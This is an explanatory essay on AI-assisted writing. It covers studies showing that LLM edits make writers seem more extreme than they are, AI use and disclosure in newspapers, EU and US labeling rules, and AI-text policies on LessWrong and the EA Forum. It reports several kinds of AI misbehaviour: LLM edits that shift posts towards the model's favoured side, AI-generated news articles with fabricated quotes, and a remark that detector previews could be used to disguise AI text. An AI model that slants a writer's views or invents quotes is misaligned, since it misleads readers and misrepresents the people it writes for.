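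People who try to sound like themselves when editing AI drafts may only partly succeed. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, to match their own style. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, which suggests they were paying attention. Their edits moved the texts towards their own style, as measured by a model trained to recognise authors, but the results were still closer to the LLM's style than to theirs. Yet the participants rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than the ones they had written alone.

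The measurement may be somewhat unfair to the writers, because the researchers compared an edited text, such as an apology, with something else the person had written, and people write differently for different occasions. The model may also rely on features that the writers don't care about. But those features may well influence a stranger who tries to work out from the text what its author is like.

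A writer's later account of where her text came from is even less reliable. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 people developed ideas both alone and with a chatbot. A week later, they were less likely to remember correctly where an idea or text had come from if they had used the AI.

### Did the AI express their views better?

A distortion, as measured here, is a difference between two impressions of a writer, and the impression from her own paragraph isn't necessarily the accurate one. Many people hold firm opinions but write vaguely about them. An LLM given a writer's agreement with a proposition as 90 out of 100 may convey that better than she can. If so, the writers who said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better were right.

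The writers' other answers make this doubtful. The researchers asked writers to rate how acceptable they would find various effects of AI on their writing, from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning ambivalent. Seeming clearer scored 81 on average and seeming more informative 73, but seeming more extreme in their political opinions scored only 35. Yet the writers had approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme.

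That isn't decisive, because someone can object in general to an AI exaggerating her politics and still think this paragraph represented her views accurately. The question also named AI as the cause, which may have prompted people to object.

A more direct test compares readers' beliefs about the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were. AI assistance made readers less accurate. If the AI had expressed the writers' views better, readers should have come closer to the writers' answers. Those answers are imperfect, since people can misjudge their own confidence, but they are a better standard than either paragraph. The AI's paragraph might also have changed some writers' minds, as slanted autocomplete can, so that it matched their final opinion rather than their original one.

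Tsirtsis and colleagues had LLMs edit social media posts, and the results give another reason for doubt. Some edits moved a post from one side of an issue to the other, disproportionately towards the side the model favoured. If the edits had only brought out what the writers meant, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. However, no writer had approved the edits.

The writers were probably partly right. The AI's paragraphs were clearer, and writers may have recognised their own reasons in them, better expressed. But a paragraph can convey someone's position and reasons well and still give a false idea of how strongly she holds them.

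### Warnings, instructions and selection

Röttger and colleagues tried three remedies, the simplest of which was a warning. A new group of 669 writers repeated the task, and some had to click through a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. Depending on their group, they read that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, or both.

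None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or how often they preferred it. Each group had only about 160 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept the distortions. That may go too far, because a writer can believe a general warning and still not notice which sentence is stronger than she meant.

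The other two remedies changed the AI's output. In a third experiment, 769 writers gave the AI only their bullet points, the input that had increased apparent extremity the most. Without any remedy, AI made the writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction that explained the problem to the AI and asked it not to distort the writer's position, the shift was 6.2 points. The instruction may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and most of the distortion remained.

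Generating several paragraphs and picking the most faithful one did work. The researchers used the readers' ratings from the main experiment to train two reward models, which score text. One predicted how extreme readers would find an AI's paragraph. The other used only the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme readers would find the paragraph she would have written herself. The AI then wrote ten candidates, and the program chose the one with the smallest penalty for missing the second model's prediction.

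Suppose the target is 70 on the 0–100 scale of agreement, which is 20 points from neutral. One candidate would come across at 76, which is 6 points too extreme, and another at 63, which is 7 points too moderate. The program multiplies the error by 0.688 when a candidate is too extreme and by 0.448 when it is too moderate, because more writers had objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. The penalties are about 4.1 and 3.1, so it picks the moderate candidate.

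This remedy cut the extremity shift by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers liked the result less, preferring the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without the remedy. With the selected paragraphs, the gains in how confident and clear writers seemed also shrank by about 27% each, and the gain in how knowledgeable they seemed shrank by about 17%.

This seems to be because readers don't judge these qualities separately. Paragraphs they found more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). For example, "The council should refuse to license driverless taxis" is clear and sounds firmer than "I'm not convinced that these taxis are ready for our narrower streets". If an LLM restores the hedges, the paragraph represents a hesitant writer more accurately, but she may feel that it has become weaker.

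Companies train their models partly on what people prefer, so they have little commercial reason to offer a more faithful assistant that users like less. Even so, writers preferred the more faithful AI paragraph to their own nearly half the time. A writing tool could also show the writer its prediction instead of acting on it, telling her that readers would probably place her at 85 when she placed herself at 70. That would give her something specific to correct, which the pop-up warnings didn't.

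### Trust and persuasion

The last two experiments tested whether the distortions affect what readers do. Both used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main experiment, in which the AI had worked from the writer's bullet points. Readers' ratings of the two versions had differed a lot in half of the pairs and very little in the other half.

In the trust experiment, 802 readers each saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of it to send to the paragraph's author. They were told that the author would receive three times what they sent and could send some back. A reader who sent 12p expected the author to get 36p and hoped for a fair share of it. The amount sent therefore measured how much readers trusted someone they knew only from one paragraph.

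Readers trusted writers more when AI had helped them, and the advantage was larger in the pairs with more distortion. The writer was the same person in both versions, so she had not earned the extra trust. The game doesn't show whether that trust was misplaced, because no writer really made a decision and the researchers paid every reader one and a half times what she had sent.

In the persuasion experiment, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Each also read an irrelevant text for comparison, on a subject such as coral reefs or lighthouses. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers further towards the writer's position than the writers' own paragraphs did, and again the advantage grew with the distortion.

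The finding that the effect grows with distortion is weaker evidence than the basic comparison between AI-assisted and unaided text. The researchers selected pairs in which the two versions had already received very different ratings, rather than randomly distorting some paragraphs more than others. The gap will often be widest where the writer's own paragraph was poor and would have earned little trust and persuaded few people anyway. So some of the effect may come from better writing. Readers aren't mistaken to find an argument more convincing because it is clearer, though they may be mistaken to trust its author more because an LLM made her sound friendly.

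### Other writers, later models and suspicious readers

All the paragraphs were about British politics, and people who sign up for a paid online study may write hurriedly about a proposition they didn't choose. The bus driver would probably put more care into an article about her own job, leaving the LLM less to improve. Her readers could also judge her by more than the wording, since the newspaper would print her occupation and some of them might know her. Nobody knows whether distortions of this size also arise in job applications, personal letters or languages other than English.

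Claude Sonnet 4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, all models from 2025, distorted readers' impressions of the writers by almost exactly the same amount on average, which suggests a shared cause. The researchers think the cause is training on human ratings, since people may rate answers higher when they sound informed, confident and cheerful. Newer models also learn from human preferences, so they may well have the same tendency, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

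Readers seldom suspect AI involvement unprompted, even now that so many people use it. In experiments described in The Conversation, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people in the United States. Participants who knew nothing about the source judged the sender as favourably as those who had been told that a person wrote the message. People who often used AI themselves were no more suspicious.

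Readers who know that AI helped write a message seem to treat it as weaker evidence about its sender. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 399 people to imagine receiving messages from an acquaintance, some with a label saying that AI had helped to write them. The label made senders seem less warm when they apologized or said thank you, and less cold when they blamed the reader. This is a sensible response to a tool that makes writers look alike, but a person who means every word of an apology, and asked an LLM only to tidy it up, gets less credit for being sorry.

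## AI-written text in newspapers and public debate

Newspaper readers generally assume that the reporter or columnist named at the top of an article wrote it. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used the detector Pangram to estimate how often an AI had written some of the text. They checked 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%. A mixed label doesn't show how the reporter and the AI divided the work.

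AI use varied widely by newspaper, topic and language. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% in larger ones. Some chain owners' papers had rates above 15%, while others' had rates below 1%. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic, and articles about war and crime had some of the lowest. Pangram flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English. Machine translation probably doesn't explain that gap, because Pangram became less likely to flag 300 English articles after Russell and colleagues translated them into 12 languages.

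Two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote the technical report on Pangram, and the paper lists Pangram Labs as an affiliation, so they have an interest in the detector looking reliable. The researchers state in a disclaimer that their findings depend on an automated detector, that they don't claim to know who wrote any particular article, and that they accuse no journalist or newspaper of wrongdoing.

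Russell and colleagues also ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human, but on only 78.4% of those it labeled AI. If GPTZero was right every time they disagreed, and the same rates held for the whole collection, about a fifth of Pangram's AI labels would be wrong. But Pangram would also have missed some AI text, so the total would fall only from 9.1% to about 8.6%. The overall figure is therefore fairly secure, even though any single AI label could be a mistake.

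### Invented quotes and AI advice

The researchers checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Typical errors were fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates. AI articles come disproportionately from small papers, which may have less time to check facts, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Still, the papers evidently didn't call the people quoted, which would have easily caught the fabricated quotes.

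All the articles in one outlet, the *Argonaut*, turned out to be AI-generated and published under the names of reporters who didn't seem to exist. Pangram also flagged some replies in a syndicated advice column as AI-generated. The readers had written in about personal problems and asked for the columnist's own judgement, which an LLM can't supply for her, however sensible its advice.

A reporter can also publish AI text without knowing it. Pangram classified one article about tree planting at schools as human-written except for a quote praising the grant that paid for the planting. The reporter probably received the quote already written. Readers take quotation marks to mean that a particular person said the words, but that person may have only approved them.

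### Opinion pages

Russell and colleagues collected 44,803 opinion articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* since August 2022. The share Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, it flagged 4.5% of these papers' opinion articles and 0.7% of their news articles, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. The ratio was about 10 to 1 at the *Post* and less than 2 to 1 at the *Times*.

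False positives can't explain why Pangram flags a larger share of opinion articles than news articles. It flagged five of the 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used an LLM to write one, so its false positive rate on opinion articles is about 0.1%. If the rate were the same for news, about one in seven flagged news articles would be a mistake, compared with about one in 45 flagged opinion articles. Removing these mistakes would widen the gap to about 7 to 1.

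Most of the flagged opinion articles came from guests, including senators, governors, chief executives and Nobel laureates. Fewer than 0.5% of articles by the papers' regular columnists were flagged. Russell and colleagues suggest that guests lack the editorial support that staff writers have. Another likely reason is that governors have seldom written their own articles. If an LLM now drafts what a speechwriter used to, readers are no more wrong than before to assume that the governor chose the words, but they may be more wrong to assume that someone on the governor's side thought the argument through.

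Of the flagged opinion pieces from that summer, 86.5% were mixed. Detectors often flag text that an LLM has only polished, so some of these guest writers may have written a full draft and asked for smoother sentences, while others may have supplied only a few bullet points. Editors have to ask writers to find out which, and Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers require guest writers submitting an article to state how they used AI.

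### Seven disclosures in 200 articles

Newspapers almost never tell readers about AI use. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found a statement about AI in seven. They found no AI policy on the websites of 186 of the newspapers. Twelve others allowed AI under certain conditions, and two prohibited it, although both had published one of the flagged articles.

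The 3.5% disclosure rate is close to the share of engineering articles that carried a disclosure in 2025, but it covers only newspaper articles that had already been flagged, whereas the engineering figure covers all articles. Newspapers also have less excuse than engineers for thinking that their readers don't care. In a Pew survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people.

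### Parliaments and regulators

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) found that undisclosed LLM use has also risen steadily since 2022 in written statements from the British parliament and motions from the Swedish one. They took 1,400 texts in each language from before LLMs were in common use, had an LLM summarise each one, and had an LLM write a new text from the summary. They then trained a classifier to tell the old texts from the new ones and applied it to thousands of statements and motions published between 2021 and April 2026.

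Unlike Pangram, this classifier is simple enough that a person can see which words led to each verdict, which matters if a politician disputes one. But it was trained only on texts that an LLM had written in full, so it may do worse on a motion that an MP wrote and an LLM edited.

Suvanto and colleagues point out that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version, but officially published texts rarely carry such a label. Labelling arguably matters less for ministers' statements than for newspaper articles, because aides have long drafted these statements and the minister answers for them regardless. It matters more for a motion from a single MP, since voters may read it as a sign of what she herself cares about.

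Who is speaking matters even more in public comments to regulators. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment, and the agency has to consider the comments. *DOCKET* (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments and linked them to the provisions they discussed and to the agencies' replies. Commenters brought specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted wording from comments 11% to 26% of the time, so a phrase an LLM put in someone's comment could end up in a regulation.

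The researchers also asked LLMs how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with what people had written. The LLMs' comments sounded like public comments, but their claims were mostly those that government bodies and companies make. They seldom included the points that labor unions, advocates or private individuals had raised, even when the researchers told the model to write as a particular kind of person.

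Suppose the bus driver asks an LLM to write a comment on a proposed federal rule for driverless taxis and tells it only her job. The comment may well be one a taxi company could have sent, but with her name on it. If thousands of drivers did the same, the agency would see broad public support for the industry's concerns and little sign of the drivers' own. Giving the LLM her complaints would probably help, but she would need to know them first.

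### The European Union's labeling rule

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires professional users of AI, whom it calls deployers, to disclose when text published to inform the public on matters of public interest has been generated or manipulated by AI. This duty took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July postponed the Act's rules for many high-risk systems but did not delay the duty to label text.

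Companies that make AI systems have a separate duty to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Publishers had no such grace period, but they don't have to label text generated before August.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, define "public interest" broadly, to cover politics, public services, health, consumer safety and most economic or scientific news. Text that communicates opinions counts as informing the public, so columns are included. Fantasy novels are not covered, and neither is a news summary that a chatbot shows to only one user. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can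 settle what the Act means.

The duty disappears if two conditions are met:

1. A person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it.
2. A person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission reads "review" as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least check the facts. Editors exercise control only if they can approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, and actually do so. Correcting the spelling, having a policy that nobody applies, letting another AI do the checking, or approving a text after a quick glance is not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption.

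Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The publisher must make the responsible party's name and contact details easy to find, for example in a website's legal information.

### A column that needs no label

Suppose a columnist at a regional newspaper in France has run out of time. She types one line into Claude, asking for 700 words against the city's plan to license driverless taxis. Claude writes the column and she sends it to her editor unchanged. The editor, who has covered transport for years, checks the two accident figures, corrects one, and deletes a claim about insurance that he can't confirm. The column appears the next morning under her name and photograph.

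The column falls under Article 50(4) because the newspaper published it and taxi licensing is a matter of public interest. The newspaper is the deployer, since the Commission doesn't treat employees as separate deployers. But the editor examined the column's substance, and the company that publishes the newspaper is legally responsible for the column and gives its address on the website. The column can therefore lawfully appear without a label.

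Small changes to the story would change the result:

| What happened before publication | Is a label required? |
|---|---|
| The editor checked the facts and the argument | No |
| The editor only fixed the spelling | Yes |
| Another AI checked the column, and the editor skimmed it | Yes |
| The editor checked it, and an AI then rewrote the ending | Yes |

If the newspaper obeyed the law, a reader of the unlabeled column can assume that someone wrote or checked it and that a company is responsible for it. The law doesn't require the columnist to have chosen the words or given driverless taxis much thought.

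This arrangement gives newspapers a reason to check their AI articles, since checking lets them avoid a label that might frighten readers away. The Commission insists on a check of facts, which people do fairly well. A newspaper that printed fabricated quotes because nobody had looked them up would have had to label the article. Review is a much weaker safeguard against an AI making a writer seem more certain than she is, because an editor can't correct that without knowing how certain she was.

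The exemption also tends to remove the label requirement where readers trust bylines most, because established papers with editors will seldom need a label, while amateur websites without an editor will. Nobody outside the newsroom can see whether a review took place. The authorities can fine offenders up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but they would first have to discover that there was no review.

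The rule may not apply to the bus driver's article. Someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose isn't a deployer, and that probably covers a driver who writes one unpaid article. The newspaper may not be a deployer either, because it didn't decide how she used the AI, and the guidelines exclude those who merely spread other people's AI text. If neither is a deployer, nobody would have to label her article, even if no editor had read it. A freelance journalist who used an LLM in the same way would be a deployer, because she writes for a living.

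### Bills in New York and New Jersey

As of October 2026, no American state had a law on how newsrooms use AI, but New York was close to having one. In June its legislature passed a bill, the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (New York State Senate, 2025). It would require a conspicuous notice at the top of news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI, or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. Its definition of news media includes newsletters, podcasts and entertainment programmes.

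Earlier versions of the bill also included protections for sources, compulsory human oversight of AI systems and a duty to tell staff about new AI tools. Legislators removed all three, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto what remains.

New York would exempt content that is eligible for copyright registration. Because American copyright requires human authorship, this exemption depends on who created the text rather than on who checked it, as in Europe. The French column would be hard to exempt in New York, because correcting a figure and cutting one claim adds almost no human expression to 700 words by Claude. The paper would have a much better case if the columnist had rewritten half the column.

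Editors would struggle to apply this test. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that works containing AI material can be copyrightable if they reflect enough human authorship, which officials and courts decide case by case. Editors would have to guess whether each article qualified, and a generous reading of the exemption could cover nearly any article with a human-written paragraph. The institute, which opposes the bill, expects newspapers either to label everything to be safe or to stop using AI, and thinks small newsrooms would suffer most. If newspapers labeled everything, the labels would not help readers tell which articles used AI.

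Supporters of outside regulation have reason to doubt that newspapers can regulate themselves. Jon Schleuss, the president of the journalists' union NewsGuild, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. Most of the papers that Russell and colleagues checked had no public guidelines.

The strongest objections are constitutional. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the state would be forcing newspapers to print its preferred message about a disputed technology. American courts let the state require more disclosure in advertising than in journalism, and Hochul has signed a law that requires advertisers to label AI-generated performers. Rottman also worries that a hostile official could suppress unwelcome coverage by getting a court to order a newspaper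 to stop violating the act. Under the bill, the attorney general wouldn't have to prove that an unlabeled article had harmed anyone.

Hochul gave a hint of how she sees such questions in November, when she vetoed a different bill that would have made AI companies warn users that chatbots can be wrong. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she feared the bill would violate free-speech protections because it covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual. The FAIR News Act also covers entertainment, but only from news media, and a notice that AI made something is easier to defend as factual than a warning that it may be false.

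A bill that New Jersey legislators proposed in 2025 would require a label on any AI-generated content, credit for the original source and a disclaimer that the text may not reflect that source accurately (Janoski and Knapp, 2025, *New Jersey bill seeking to restrict media use of AI*). The bill, which was in committee in August 2025, would also prohibit news organisations from using AI in place of professional staff. The media scholar Jeff Jarvis asked whether journalists would have to label every translation and transcript. Janoski and Knapp's article ends with a note that AI had spellchecked it.

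| | EU, Article 50(4) | New York bill | New Jersey bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a label | AI text on matters of public interest | News content substantially created by AI | Any AI-generated news content |
| Exempt | Text that a person reviewed and someone answers for | Content eligible for copyright | No general exemption reported |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1,000, then $5,000 for each repeat | $10,000, doubled and then tripled for repeats |
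| The French column | No label | Probably a label | A label, and perhaps a ban |

### A label in the code and a ban on comments

Laws like these specify when publishers must disclose AI use, but not how to make the disclosure readable by computers. HTML, the language used to write web pages, lets developers attach attributes to any part of a page, for instance to state that a paragraph is in Spanish. Web developers have proposed a new attribute that would state what part AI played in that piece of the page. A newspaper could then mark a summary as AI-written without casting doubt on the human-written article beneath it.

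An HTML attribute that declares AI text would help search engines, and researchers could count declared text instead of estimating the amount with a detector. But readers don't see HTML attributes unless their browser displays them. An attribute alone therefore wouldn't satisfy Article 50(4), because the Commission wants labels that people can notice without special tools. As with other voluntary declarations, readers could conclude little from its absence.

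Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, bans AI-generated and AI-edited comments in its guidelines because the site is meant for conversation between people. The ban applies even if the user has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it. It also applies to users who have an LLM correct their imperfect English, which is hard on people who know the subject better than they know English.

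A forum can justify such a strict rule more easily than a state can, since someone who dislikes it can post elsewhere and deleting a comment does very little harm. But the rule is hard to enforce because, as Suvanto and colleagues note, detectors are more likely to misclassify short texts, and most comments are short. Moderators have to rely mainly on how a comment reads and on whether its author seems to know what is in it when somebody replies.

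## How forums that discuss AI safety handle AI-written posts

Much of the public argument about whether advanced AI is dangerous takes place on two forums. LessWrong began as a site about clear reasoning, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Authors can publish on either without an editor asking how they wrote the text. Both forums at first relied on writers to judge their own AI use, but now rely heavily on the AI detector Pangram.

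### LessWrong's rule of March 2025

In March 2025, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let established users write with an LLM if they added significant value to what it produced, vouched for everything in the post, and left out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand. The moderators suggested spending at least one minute reading and editing for every 50 words. First-time writers could not submit any AI text.

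Writers also had to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". One commenter pointed out that they could tell the LLM not to write that way. Yet this condition had more effect than the others. A year later, LessWrong admitted that it had amounted to a ban on LLM use, which moderators had enforced fairly consistently against new users and "very inconsistently" against established ones. Moderators review only new users' posts before they appear, which probably explains part of the difference.

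An unusual rule from the 2025 policy, still in force, covers AI agents, meaning LLMs that act on their own. An agent normally needs a human co-author who puts real thought into the post and vouches for it. But it may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and has good reason to believe that publishing it will substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. The moderators think this is most likely to apply to an AI whose existence is not public. Such a post is not presented as human-written, so its byline doesn't mislead readers.

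### Labeled blocks

The policy that replaced the 2025 rule in March 2026 draws on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay about testimony. The moderators' concern is that LLM-written text is not the testimony of the person who posted it, and they take no position on whether an LLM can testify. If a reader asks an author why she is so confident of a claim, the moderators don't want her to reply that the LLM wrote that sentence and she isn't confident of it.

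Authors must now put "LLM output" in a visually separate block with the model's name at the top. The moderators define the term as follows:

| LLM output | Not LLM output |
|---|---|
| Text that an LLM wrote | Text that a person wrote and an LLM lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially edited | A person's own wording of facts or arguments that an LLM helped to find or develop |
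| Text that an LLM wrote and a person edited | Code |

The policy's only guidance on what counts as "substantially" is "We'll know it when we see it." Oliver Habryka, an administrator of the site, wrote in the comments that changing a few scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy. By that standard, the cardiologist who had ChatGPT improve three paragraphs of her paper would need to put them in a block.

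The site automatically rejects a post if the text outside its LLM blocks scores above a threshold on the AI detector. The moderators lowered that threshold and extended automatic rejection to established users. Newcomers are allowed to use almost no AI, and a first post made up mostly of LLM blocks will probably be rejected too. People who aren't fluent in English can write in their own language and ask an LLM for a word-for-word translation, which the moderators say doesn't usually trigger the detector.

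The policy deliberately does not cover where ideas come from. An author can ask an LLM for the strongest objections to a proposal, restate them in her own words and publish them without putting them in a block. One commenter said it was far more important to know where the ideas came from than who had chosen the words. The moderators' choice is still defensible, because an author has to understand an argument well enough to restate it. But readers who assume that she thought of it herself will be wrong.

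The blocks also have practical problems. At first they differed from the surrounding text mainly in their typeface, and several readers couldn't tell where the AI text ended. One person using a feed reader saw no marking at all. Other readers skip the blocks, and an author who expects this has a reason to leave AI text unlabeled and hope the detector misses it.

### Posts that begin as dictation

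Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher whose posts are widely read on the site, asked whether he would have to put entire posts in a block. He dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of his past writing, and asks it to preserve his voice. He then edits the result until he is happy with it. This seemed to count as LLM output under the rules as written, since an LLM wrote the text and a person edited it. Nanda said that if he had had to label his earlier posts this way, he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He proposed a scale on which authors could show how much an LLM had contributed.

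A moderator replied that a scale of AI involvement would defeat the purpose. Posts on LessWrong often describe the author's own reactions, such as being surprised by a result, and readers can't tell from a "half AI-written" label which of those reactions were real.

Nanda then suggested that authors could say they stood by a post "as much as if I'd written it myself". He said most of the wording in his case was his own and he would cut any false testimony. The moderators thought this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because new users attached similar assurances to poor AI text every day, and established users did so less often but still too often.

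Experiments on AI-assisted writing mostly support the moderators. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, British writers approved AI paragraphs that made them seem more extreme than they were, and said the paragraphs reflected their opinions well. But Nanda's judgement is probably better than theirs, because he starts with a full draft, which reduced the distortion in the study, and writes about his own field under his own name.

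The moderators checked four of Nanda's posts, found that none triggered the detector, and told him the posts needed no blocks. Habryka explained that he hadn't had dictation in mind when considering the policy, and that a lightly edited transcript counts as the author's own writing. Authors who have used more AI than that but stand by every word can ask the moderators to look at a post before it goes up.

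This outcome was sensible but hard to predict from the written rule. One commenter complained that the real rule seemed to be an AI detector, "including the one in [Habryka's] head". Another critic argued that vague rules punish scrupulous people, who will stop using LLMs while others carry on and publish more. This critic wanted a filter that lets readers find posts written without LLMs, and strict rules only for users with little standing on the site.

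A moderator answered that the new policy was almost strictly more permissive than the old one. That is true of the written rules, since established users can publish as much AI text as they like in the blocks. But automatic rejection makes the site stricter for established users who had been ignoring the old rule.

Another author, in a similar position to Nanda, had finished two-thirds of a long series of posts by dictating them and having Claude clean up the transcripts. He noticed no typical LLM phrases and no points that Claude had added or dropped, and said he would be very sad to put it all in a block. He later said that the cleaned-up transcripts were "basically useless" and that he was rewriting everything by hand.

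He mostly blamed his dictation. The posts explained difficult ideas that he already understood, so when he judged the transcripts, he didn't see how much explanation other readers would need. He used the transcripts as an outline but replaced nearly every sentence. His case shows that an author can sincerely approve a text and be wrong about it. It doesn't show that Claude misrepresented him, since a careful human typist would have left the same gaps. Still, a tidy transcript may have looked finished sooner than a messy one would have.

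### A test on LessWrong's own archive

Some newcomers whose posts were flagged insisted that they hadn't used AI. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026), who helps run LessWrong, describes an attempt to find out whether the detector, Pangram, could be wrong about them. Ruby also hoped to win a bounty by catching it in an error.

In mid-November 2026, Ruby ran Pangram on 1,226 passages that 658 authors had published on the site before 2020, choosing ones that seemed likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-written. Pangram flagged none of them, nor any of 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, nearly all published before ChatGPT's release. With no errors in 1,857 passages, the true false positive rate on writing like this is unlikely to be above about 0.16%, and may well be lower because Ruby picked difficult cases.

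Ruby then checked samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year. In 2026, Pangram flagged 74% of the new users' posts, up from 16% in 2024, and 6% of the established users' posts, up from 3%. Because the samples are small, with five flagged posts making up that 6%, the true share for established users in 2026 could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. But the gap between the two groups is far too large to be chance.

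Because so many newcomers submit AI text, a flag on a newcomer's post is almost certainly right. Suppose 1,000 newcomers submit posts and 260 of them used no AI. At a false positive rate of 0.16%, Pangram would probably flag none of those 260 and about 740 of the others. The archive can't show how Pangram treats human posts polished by an LLM, because nobody was polishing posts with LLMs before 2020. Some newcomers who say they wrote their own posts may mean that an LLM only smoothed the English. A flag would then be correct about the wording but unfair to someone who didn't know that this counted as AI writing.

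### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's moderators chose a looser policy. They decided against a ban because some writers find LLMs very helpful for getting ideas across and some readers don't mind (EA Forum, 2026). They also decided against relying only on readers' votes, because an LLM can turn a couple of bullet points into something that looks like a good post, and readers may spend time on it before they discover how little it contains. So the moderators allow AI text, tell readers about it, and make poor posts less visible.

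At first, authors had to disclose AI writing themselves at the top of a post. Disclosures became less informative because some people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary ones, while low-effort AI posts opened with false statements that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. One commenter thought the forum's warning box had scared people into declaring everything, and was tired of reading about copy-editing before reaching the first line of an essay.

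On 3 July 2026 the forum stopped asking authors about AI use and began running each new post through Pangram. Its software assigns one of four results: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators had already been using Pangram to settle doubtful cases and found it "remarkably accurate". They chose broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can appeal a label to the moderators.

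The automatic label solves the problem of false disclosures because it doesn't depend on the author's honesty, but it tells readers less than an honest disclosure would. The forum's moderators approve of an author going back and forth with an LLM, from a spoken outline to bullet points to an essay and back, until the post is good. They discourage publishing an unedited essay that an LLM wrote from bullet points. Pangram could give both posts the same label. The programmer Armin Ronacher, discussing *Interpreting Pangram* (2026), says that people who use an LLM as a writing assistant often find their posts labeled 100% AI, which doesn't match how they feel about the posts.

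Authors can also save a draft and see within seconds which label it will get. An author who rewrites a draft until the label disappears may end up with a post in her own words, but another could use the preview to test ways of disguising AI text.

Commenters disagreed about whether the label measures the right thing. One argued that a person could adopt an AI's bad reasoning, write it up in her own words and avoid the label, while someone who checked and refined an AI's draft many times could still get one. Someone replied that votes can deal with bad reasoning, because readers can judge an argument for themselves, but they can't see whose words they are reading. He wanted to know when an AI was between him and the author, even if the post was good. That seems a fair reason to label wording, provided readers don't treat the label as a verdict on quality.

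If the bus driver posted her article against driverless taxis on these forums, the results would probably be as follows:

| How she produced it | LessWrong, first post | LessWrong, established user | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it; LLM fixed the grammar | Risky, but probably not flagged | Ordinary text | No label |
| Wrote a draft; LLM rewrote it | Rejected | LLM block | Some label, depending on the score |
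| Gave bullet points; LLM drafted | Rejected | LLM block | "Mostly" or "~Entirely" |
| Typed one line; LLM did the rest | Rejected | LLM block, which many would skip | "~Entirely", and less visible if the post is poor |
| Wrote up an LLM's argument in her own words | Ordinary text | Ordinary text | No label |

### Writing about AI companies with their own tools

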